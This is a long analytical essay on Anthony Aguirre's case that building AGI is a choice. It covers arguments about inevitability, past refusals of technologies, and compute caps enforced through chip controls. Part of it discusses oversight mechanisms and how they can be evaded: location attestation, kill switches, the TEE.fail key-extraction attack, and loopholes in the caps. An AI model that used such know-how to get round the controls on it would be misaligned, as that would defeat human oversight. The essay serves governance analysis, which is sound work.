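# Anthony Aguirre's argument that building AGI is a choice, not an inevitability

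## What does Aguirre mean by calling AGI a choice?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly every intellectual task a person can. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build one. Superintelligence, which might follow, is AI so far beyond human ability that it could outmatch whole companies or states, not just individual people. People in and around these companies often say that both will come whatever anyone decides.

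Anthony Aguirre thinks building AGI is a choice rather than an inevitability. He is a cosmologist who holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and he helped create the forecasting site Metaculus. He also runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He was its executive director when he published his main essay on AGI, and the institute's profile, *Anthony Aguirre*, now lists him as president and CEO.

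Aguirre published the first version of the essay in November 2023 and revised it in September 2024. The revised text, *Close the Gates* (2024), called for an indefinite hard limit on the computation that goes into any one neural network, the kind of trained program behind modern AI, and on the speed at which it runs. The "gates" mark the point past which AI does better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual work, and "gate closure" is his term for the legal and technical limits that would keep AI from passing it. In the first version he had said that no system could reason reliably through many formal steps, but he had to retract this when OpenAI's o1-preview model proved good at it. In March 2025 he rewrote the whole essay as *Keep the Future Human*. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from May 2026, he argues for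 purpose-built tools under human control and against races to replace people.

### Three claims of inevitability

What Aguirre argues against is really three claims, and a person can hold one without the others.

The broadest argument that AGI is inevitable is that whatever is possible gets built. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist behind the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who disputes the remark in his newsletter Obsolete, finds the same idea in effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement. Its adherents derive the coming of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics, and its manifesto calls "technocapital" an engine that "cannot be stopped".

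In a more practical version of the inevitability argument, people might want to stop building AGI but could not enforce a ban. Software costs almost nothing to copy and easily crosses borders, so a ban would seem to require worldwide surveillance. Aguirre raises this worry himself before answering it, writing that placing worldwide limits on what complex and unpredictable software can do "seems like a virtually impossible problem".

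Another argument for inevitability is that a rival would build AGI anyway. According to Lovely's newsletter, people in the AI labs reason that if they hold back, someone less responsible will go ahead. Governments hear similar advice. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aguirre expects people to answer any proposal to slow down by saying that "they" will rush ahead, with Americans meaning China and Chinese people meaning America.

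People still claim that AGI is inevitable, even as the technology has come closer. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of one of the big labs who mentioned superintelligence in passing, "which we cannot stop at this point". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees the claim as self-interested, since the people who call superintelligence inevitable also present themselves as the only ones who can make it safe. That may be so, but a claim can serve its speaker and still be true, so Aguirre needs an argument that this one is false.

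### The argument

Aguirre writes that the only known way to make powerful general AI is to run enormous computations on neural networks. Training the leading systems of early 2025, which means producing them from data, took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many. These computations take specialised chips and a great deal of money, so nobody runs them by accident, and "there is a sense in which not doing them is easy". If humanity simply lost interest in AGI, it would never build it.

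Aguirre also mentions that we are used to technical difficulty holding technology back, but the key scientific problems in AI have turned out to be easier than people expected. Any restraint therefore has to come from people.

Companies go to this trouble for profit and because others are doing it. A program that replaces a worker is worth more to an employer than one that makes the worker more productive, because it saves the worker's wages, and wages make up a large share of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. States want military advantage and fear that whoever gets AGI first will gain a lead that no one can close. These motives are strong, but they depend on what the law allows, who pays for the damage and what everyone else is doing, all of which governments can change.

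Aguirre's liability proposals best show how this choice would work. He would make developers liable for any harm caused by a system that combines high autonomy, generality and capability, even if no one proves they were at fault. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and in the worst cases criminally liable. Ordinary liability rules would apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build full AGI because their own leaders would bear the risk. He would back these rules with licences, caps on computation and an agreement that includes at least the United States and China.

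Keep The Future Human's *Executive summary* calls the political and social will to act the "key missing ingredient". In *Chapter 10*, Aguirre concludes that the supposed inevitability of AGI is "a choice masquerading as fate".

Aguirre does call some things inevitable. He writes in the summary that if the race goes on much longer, there is "an inevitable winner: AI itself". Later in the same text, he calls the creation of superhuman AGI "far from inevitable". These claims are consistent because the first is conditional. He thinks the outcome is close to settled if the race continues, but that governments can still call it off.

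Aguirre's plan also assumes that many people already want to stop, though creating that desire may be the hardest step. His chapter on how to stop begins "Suppose the desire to stop developing AGI and superintelligence were widespread and powerful", then turns to chips and treaties. In a footnote, he says the desire might come from intense work by advocacy groups or a "pretty significant" disaster caused by AI. In another, he concedes that efforts to prevent great powers from getting a technology they badly want have a poor record, which is why he needs Washington and Beijing each to decide against superintelligence independently.

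The choice belongs to humanity, acting through governments, if enough people want to use it. No single engineer, company or government has it, and Aguirre agrees that, in the present frame of mind, none of those racing to build AGI can stop alone. Someone could accept all of this and still bet heavily that AGI is coming, but the bet would rest on a guess about politics rather than on anything in the technology.

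### What he would stop and what he would keep

Aguirre argues for stopping because he thinks AGI built on the present course would bring some mixture of social upheaval faster than institutions can handle, war between powers that fear each other's lead, and loss of control over systems that nobody knows how to make reliably obedient or well disposed. Such systems could also improve themselves into superintelligence. He also thinks AGI would absorb power rather than grant it to whoever builds it. He leaves open the option of building AGI later if someone finds a way to make it with strong safety guarantees and the world agrees to it after a real discussion.

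Aguirre does not want to stop AI in general. He uses "Tool AI" to mean AI that lacks at least one of three properties (high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence) or that people otherwise keep under guaranteed control. One example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It is far better than any human at that task, and it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. An assistant that knows a great deal but takes no actions would also count, as would a set of modest components whose joint work people can follow. He uses "guarantee" as a safety engineer would, to mean a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a reason to trust that estimate.

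Aguirre argues that doctors and scientists could use tools like these to get almost everything people hope for from AGI, only later. He grants that the delay is "a real cost" but accepts it, because people can still get the benefits after waiting and may lose everything if they rush.

Aguirre partly concedes that this boundary may not hold. He admits that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Since he wrote, AI companies have been making general models more autonomous by giving them tools and increasingly long tasks.

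### Does AGI in his sense already exist?

Aguirre redefines AGI as autonomous general intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. When he wrote, only humans combined all three to a high degree. Appendix D of the essay uses this definition to set risk tiers. The Future of Life Institute describes the method as counting how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree, from 0 to 3, with a top tier for models that also exceed a cap on computation. The scheme relies on "safety cases", which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough.

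| Tier | Which systems | Condition for training | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove and other requirements |
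| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited until nations agree to lift the cap |

The meaning of "strong" is crucial here, and the appendix sets a fairly low threshold for it. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. GPT-4 does not, but it is strong in generality because it handles many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Strong intelligence means expert-level performance on the tasks a system does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre already considered o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, strong in intelligence in March 2025, so models of that family lacked only strong autonomy.

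It is hard to see what is missing now. The coding agents of late 2026 plan a job, then write, test and repair the program without anyone supervising each step, which is a good deal more than a trading bot does. In the blog post *Reaching AGI*, the programmer Reece (2026) reports that in a single year AI went from helping him write code to writing better code than he can. He was prompted to write the post by OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra that September, when Greg Brockman, the company's president, left reporters to judge whether Astra is AGI and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Duignan (2026), in *Chapter 8 AGI-ism*, cites an earlier article in *Nature* that went further and treated the problem of creating AGI as solved.

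Brockman had a product to launch and was not applying Aguirre's definition, but he was right by the test in the appendix. An agent like this is strong in all three properties, so it belongs in RT-3, or in RT-4 if it exceeds the cap.

The executive summary sets a much stricter test, under which full AGI combines the three properties "at levels matching or exceeding top human capability". The body of the essay defines this as doing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without needing help or oversight, which no single human can do. Such a system could run a company and do any job that people do mainly by computer or phone at least as well as whoever has the job today.

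By this measure, AGI has not arrived, though it may be near. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is advancing alarmingly fast, wrote in *AI #195* (2026), the 19 November issue of his weekly newsletter, that AIs "capable of all remote work" might or might not come within a year. That standard is very close to Aguirre's.

So by the appendix's definition of AGI, the choice to build it has already been made. This does not prove that building it was inevitable, since no government had put Aguirre's limits in place. Under RT-3, a developer could still train and release such a system with an approved plan and a guaranteed limit on the harm, although Aguirre says nobody yet knows how to give that guarantee for systems this capable. Governments can still decide whether to impose those conditions on agents that people already use, but Aguirre warns that rolling back a system after release is exceedingly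 difficult.

Building full AGI and superintelligence is still a choice in the ordinary sense. Governments could decide whether agents that do expert work in some fields will be developed to do it in all fields, and whether agents may improve themselves without limit. In 2025 Aguirre proposed holding AI's general capability at "approximately human level". Some agents have since passed that level in programming, so governments acting today would have to either set the limit slightly higher than he proposed or roll back some existing capabilities.

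## Do past refusals of technology show that AGI can be refused?

Aguirre disputes the claim that whatever is possible gets built by listing things that people could have built and did not, or built and then gave up. In the 2024 essay, he names human cloning, human germ-line engineering (changes to DNA that a person's descendants inherit), eugenics and advanced bioweapons. His 2025 list is broader: nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction, space weapons, environmentally destructive processes, human bioengineering and eugenics.

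In footnote 100 of the 2025 essay, Aguirre adds the example of armies of cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers. He thinks they are probably feasible, yet no military has developed them. He stresses that militaries chose not to do so themselves, because he concedes that outsiders rarely stop a great power.

The lists include both things people never did and things they did and later limited. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws before the practice was discredited, and thousands of nuclear weapons still exist. Aguirre's wording covers both kinds, since he refers to technologies that humanity either chose not to develop or chose to stop advancing. But he wants governments to stop full AGI before anyone builds it, and few of his examples were stopped that early.

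### Five cases

As far as anyone knows, no cloned human has ever been born. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and Garrison Lovely writes in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that human cloning has been technically possible for over a decade. Many countries ban it, but no binding global treaty does, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration on it in 2005.

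The refusal of germ-line editing has held less well. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. China imprisoned him for three years, according to WYSU's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025).

Companies are now trying again, more openly. Undark (2026) lists three startups that want to edit embryos for pregnancy: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie now runs Origin Genomics, which Stein (2026) covers in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*. *Build-A-Baby*, published by Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, reports that Preventive has money from Sam Altman and is looking for sites abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

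Scientists have pushed back. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) describes an appeal by three organisations, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT). The three repeated it that November, after news of the commercial efforts, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) puts lack of medical need first among its objections, ahead of safety and ethics. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already screen their embryos, so society gives up little by refusing to edit them.

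Biological weapons had a clearer military use. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992.

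States limited the spread of nuclear weapons but kept their arsenals. Lovely recalls that in the 1960s and 1970s many analysts expected every country that could build a bomb to do so. Instead, governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen weapons programmes, and Lovely credits much of this to deliberate diplomacy, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The world's stock of warheads is below 20% of its 1986 peak. Even so, nine states have the bomb, and none of the great powers that had it in 1968 has given it up.

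The most complete success is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments ended nearly all production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. It helped that chemical companies had other coolants to sell and that cheating could be detected in the air. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell within a few years.

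| Case | Military or commercial pull | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Weak, and slow to pay off | Low in the laboratory | Ordinary reproduction, fertility treatment | No known births |
| Germ-line editing | Modest, now growing | Low in the laboratory | Embryo screening, in most cases | Births in China; startups now pursuing it |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Low: vaccine work uses similar equipment | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Near-universal ban, with massive Soviet cheating |
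| Nuclear weapons | Very strong | Fairly high for tests and large plants | None as powerful, though a nuclear-armed ally can help | Few new owners; great powers keep theirs |
| CFCs | Strong | High: instruments find them in the air | Good, at moderate cost | Nearly complete phase-out |

The strength of the incentive to build a technology doesn't alone determine whether it is given up. CFCs were worth a great deal of money and still almost disappeared. Bioweapons appealed to fewer generals, yet the Soviet Union violated the ban on them for nearly two decades. But the great powers built and kept nuclear weapons, for which the incentive was strongest and there was no substitute. The incentive to build AGI would be at least as strong, because companies want it as much as armies do.

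### How often do people hold back?

A handful of famous cases may be a poor sample. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that restraint is common. Her examples of valuable technologies that people have drastically slowed for reasons of safety or ethics include nuclear energy, fracking, gene drives, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

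Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even when nobody resists a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Lovely notes that the computing power to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, existed more than a decade before anyone used it to train such a model.

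AI Impacts has looked for harder cases. To count under AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, an actor must have had a chance to gain substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harm that would fall on others. The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three candidates, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them:

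- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
- Many countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it heavily, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
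- In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until ordinary trials had already proved several vaccines.

Regulators could block things this valuable partly because an official is blamed for approving something that goes wrong but faces no penalty for blocking something useful. Refusal also reinforces itself, since engineers who build few reactors never learn to build them cheaply. AI Impacts expects social norms to constrain AI too, if people come to see breaking the rules to build it as villainous.

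The same work gives good reasons for doubt. Much of the value in the three cases would have gone to the public, so it is unclear whether any one company or government gave up much. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that these are cases of strong resistance, and expects companies to find the value of AI easier to capture. The geoengineering taboo was also fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. And governments will break a norm if they think they can do it in secret. The group's best example is Soviet bioweapons research. Most of Aguirre's examples involve CFCs, weapons or the genetic engineering of humans, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

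Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has compiled the broadest collection of cases. It contains about 160 candidate examples of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which, he says, still need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes several. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radioactive "death dust" as a weapon. Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop machines that think.

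Maas argues that we undercount such decisions because people remember the weapons that states built but pay little attention to the unbuilt ones, and later assume that those would never have worked. This is a fair point, but some of the unbuilt things really would not have worked. Maas also says that early electric cars lost ground because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objects that batteries stored about five times as much energy for their weight or size in 2020 as in 1990, so a century ago they were simply bad. Anyone using the list as evidence would have to check each case for a similarly ordinary explanation.

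Maas does not claim that AI would be easy to restrain. States and companies found it easier to abandon a technology when it would take a long time to develop, its benefits were uncertain and the intermediate steps were unprofitable, or when a single institution controlled the work. Most of these conditions do not hold for AI, which has many developers who sell each version while they work on the next.

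### The case that useful technology always arrives

The most direct argument against all this is *The future of AI is already written*, by the three founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They do not mention Aguirre, but they attack his view that people can build tools that assist workers without building agents that replace them. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

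Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart, and two inventors filed for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar things. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found irrigation, currency, street grids and a bureaucracy that collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that people find it soon after the means exist. They estimate that the computing power for GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model.

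They explain away the apparent refusals. Countries could restrict nuclear energy, they argue, because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. They say the real test is a technology that nothing can replace, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them. They also cite three failed attempts at control: Catholic monarchs' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

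They admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. The same reply works against Aguirre's example of supersoldiers, because an army would have to wait about eighteen years for its first cloned recruits but could enlist ordinary soldiers immediately.

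Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay section by section. The peoples of ancient Mexico knew the wheel and put it on toys, but did not use it for transport. This is evidence against the claim that everyone finds and adopts the same efficient solution, but it is weaker evidence that a modern state would pass up a large advantage its rivals could see.

Drago's better objection is that Barnett and colleagues change their claim halfway through. They start by saying that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and end by saying this only of technologies that confer an overwhelming advantage. Drago thinks the second version is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that any technology people refused was not important enough. They could do that, but they could also estimate the advantage before the outcome is known. Nearly everyone in the race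 to build AGI has already estimated that its advantage would be enormous. The claim therefore predicts that someone will build AGI, which could turn out to be false.

Drago offers renewable energy as an example of steering. Governments subsidised it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on price, as it now does. But this is a case of building a substitute, which Barnett and colleagues already allow for, and the world has not given up fossil fuels, which Lovely says account for 82% of global energy production.

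The dispute therefore depends largely on whether Tool AI is a good enough substitute for AGI. Aguirre says that tools could deliver almost everything people hope for, only later. If so, AGI resembles nuclear power or CFCs, and even by the reasoning of Barnett and colleagues governments could restrain it. They deny that tools are a good enough substitute, using the example of cleaning a room. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to use it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Aguirre may well be right about patients waiting for a cure, since a cure found with tools works as well as any other. But he is probably wrong about employers, because by his own account they want to save wages, and a tool that needs a worker does not do that.

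### From cloning to AGI

Human cloning refutes the claim that whatever can be built will be built, because one exception disproves a universal claim. Even Barnett and colleagues concede this example. Aguirre needs the refutation because people do use the claim to end the discussion.

Past refusals support only part of Aguirre's argument. They don't refute the claim that people always build what gives them a quick and overwhelming advantage, and cloning has no bearing on that claim. To refute it, Aguirre would need a technology that several great powers could have built and believed would be decisive, but that all of them refused. None of the five cases fits. Geoengineering comes closest in value, with benefits perhaps a thousand times its cost, but they would arrive slowly and go to everyone.

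The evidence that technology can't be refused is weaker than it looks, however. The printing press, industrial machines and encryption software all existed before anyone tried to control them. Those failures show how hard it is to contain an invention that people already have, whereas Aguirre wants to keep one from being made. Among Barnett and colleagues' examples of failed control, only nuclear weapons involve a decision about whether to build a powerful new technology at all, and the Americans made that decision during a world war, mistakenly believing that Germany was ahead. The historian Philip Zelikow, whom Lovely quotes, says it is not clear "when or possibly even if" anyone would have built the bomb otherwise. Zelikow may be too confident, since several countries had physicists who understood the principle. Still, one weapon built under those conditions is weak evidence that powerful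 technologies always get built.

Past refusals suggest that AGI could be refused, but they don't make it likely. The refusal would have to be stronger than any on Aguirre's lists, and it would probably have to begin before most people had seen the harm. It would also have to be nearly complete. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a rule that stops most plants removes most of the risk, but a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone. A rule that some developers evaded would therefore not be enough, and people do evade prohibitions. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of superintelligence, warns that limits on AI in general may simply drive the technology "underground or offshore", much as the embryo-editing startups are now looking abroad.

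Aguirre's argument doesn't require a permanent refusal, since he leaves room for building AGI later. Barnett and colleagues say that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", but they accept that delay is possible, and Lovely replies that it matters a great deal whether AGI comes in five years, twenty or a hundred. Researchers would have decades to work on safety if a ban lasted as long as the one on cloning has, but less than five years if it collapsed as fast as the American controls on encryption did.

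## Could control of AI chips make a limit enforceable?

If a single hidden project could endanger everyone, governments would need a way to find it, and Aguirre thinks they could do so through hardware. Unlike software, the chips that train and run advanced AI are expensive, easy to count and very hard to make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch them. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to manufacture the vast majority of AI chips, and a few firms such as NVIDIA, AMD and Google design them. At each stage, rules for a handful of companies would affect almost every AI developer in the world.

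For this reason, Aguirre says a global limit would not need global surveillance. Most computer owners would never notice it. Based on figures in his 2024 essay, a top gaming card of the time would take nearly 100,000 years to do the amount of computation he now wants to prohibit. He adds that AI hardware is a fairly small part of most of these companies' business, with NVIDIA the main exception. This claim is doubtful for TSMC, which got about half its 2024 revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. But TSMC could keep selling chips under a cap, since Tool AI would need them too.

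### What the chips could do

Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, costly and hard to produce. He considers chips easier to manage because their makers can build security features into them. Many phones already accept only approved system software, and Apple can lock a stolen iPhone remotely. An AI chip could likewise hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages, so that a supervisor, which Aguirre calls the "governor", would know which chip had answered. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chip, but several bodies could share the job. If five of seven governors had to approve a computation, any three could stop it by refusing.

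The governor checks a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after time *t* means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light and dividing by 2 accounts for the return trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. (Aguirre's footnote omits the halving, so its circle is twice as wide as necessary but still contains the chip.) Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away, so a smuggler can't use them to fake a nearby location.

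Aguirre describes four other controls:

- **Approved connections.** Each chip can exchange data only with chips on a list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Metered licences.** A chip does a set amount of computation and then needs new permission. The governor can turn a model off by withholding it.
- **Speed limits.** The governor restricts how fast a model runs, for example by limiting how many chips can work together.
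- **Attested training.** The hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation that went into a model.

Location checks are the chip control closest to being ready. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist, said that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts agreed, Reuters reported in 2025. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracked its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

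Aguirre says existing chips also have the hardware for a first version of his wider scheme, and that manufacturers could add many of the controls by updating software and firmware. He concedes that a robust version would need new generations of chips. Robustness matters because a government trying to evade a cap has far more resources than a phone thief. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000. With physical access to a server, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and undermined the security checks on NVIDIA's AI chips.

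Verification researchers therefore don't rely on chips alone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, including features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. An evader would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices did not yet exist or had not faced a serious attack.

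### The caps and the largest models

Aguirre sets much higher caps on training and inference (running a finished model) in his top risk tier than in the example he gave in 2024.

| Limit | 2024 example | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Inference cap | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Training that developers must report | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cluster speed that triggers extra checks | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

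The old training cap was out of date by March 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the training compute for xAI's Grok-3 exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP that February.

The change to the inference cap is more significant. In 2024 Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text at human speed, and he argued that people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that runs much faster than that. The new cap would let such a model run at least 10,000 times faster than a person. It might still prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but it no longer keeps AI at a speed that people can follow.

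A training run at the cap of 10²⁷ operations would be hard to hide because finishing it in 100 days would take roughly 290,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chips that were standard when Aguirre wrote. Each H100 does about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or about 3.5×10²¹ in 100 days. The number of chips needed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, since an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second. A legal cap would need fixed rules for converting between different precisions.

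No publicly known model had clearly passed 10²⁷ FLOP by early December 2026, but one was very close. In July, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in October the New York Times put the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. Companies often keep these figures secret, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

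GPT-6 Astra may already exceed the cap under Aguirre's method of counting computation, which is broader than the usual one. He includes the computation used to prepare the data and, if a model learned from a larger model's output, the computation used to train the larger model. This stops a developer from evading the cap by copying a prohibited model into a smaller one.

### When better algorithms need less computation

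Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation required fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a cap would have to fall about 16-fold in three years (2.5³ ≈ 15.6) to hold capability constant. His cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would become 6.4×10²⁵, which about 19,000 H100s could reach in 100 days. By his figures, hardware also gets about 30% cheaper each year, so the cost of reaching that capability would fall about 45-fold over the same three years. He admits that if the most capable AI improves this quickly, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

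Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, criticised such limits in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). American and European rules at the time used thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing fast, since small models often outperformed much larger ones. She concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to identify the dangerous models.

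Anthropic has since published figures that support Hooker. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). That is a tenth of Aguirre's cap, and it includes the later stages of training. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on measuring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions. He estimates that even with the latest methods, a developer would need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Claude Fable 5.0, and more to match its successor. He also guesses that Anthropic's next large run, in January 2027, will use about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, which would exceed Aguirre's cap.

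Aguirre answers that an international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve. At his own estimate of the rate of improvement, the agency would already have had to cut the cap to about 2×10²⁶ FLOP since March 2025, which would put both Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra over the limit.

Aguirre's accounting also leaves a gap because it doesn't count the computation used to train models that people later discard. Companies could therefore put unlimited computing power into experiments on more efficient training while keeping every finished model under the cap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies already spend heavily on such experiments before they commit to a long training run. A cap that didn't cover research would give them more reason to do so.

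Regulators could instead limit some measure of what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects gains from better algorithms as well as more computation, but not gains from the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A governor that counts a chip's operations could not measure loss, so regulators would need access to the model or have to trust its developer.

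Aguirre says a cap is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low. He intends the caps mainly to prevent superintelligence, and relies on liability and licensing to control AGI.

### Reasoning models and scattered computers

Reasoning models improve their answers by doing more computation after training. Aguirre accounts for this by applying the 10²⁷ FLOP cap to all the computation that goes into an output, including training and reasoning. A model that used 10²⁶ FLOP in training could still reason at the maximum permitted speed for 104 days before its answer exceeded the cap.

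The inference cap applies to a whole system of connected models, so a developer couldn't avoid it by dividing one job among thousands of agents. But a governor would need to know which agents were working together, and a chip's operation count doesn't show that. Operations per second are also a poor measure of inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that memory and communication between chips matter too, and that real performance can improve much more than raw speed suggests.

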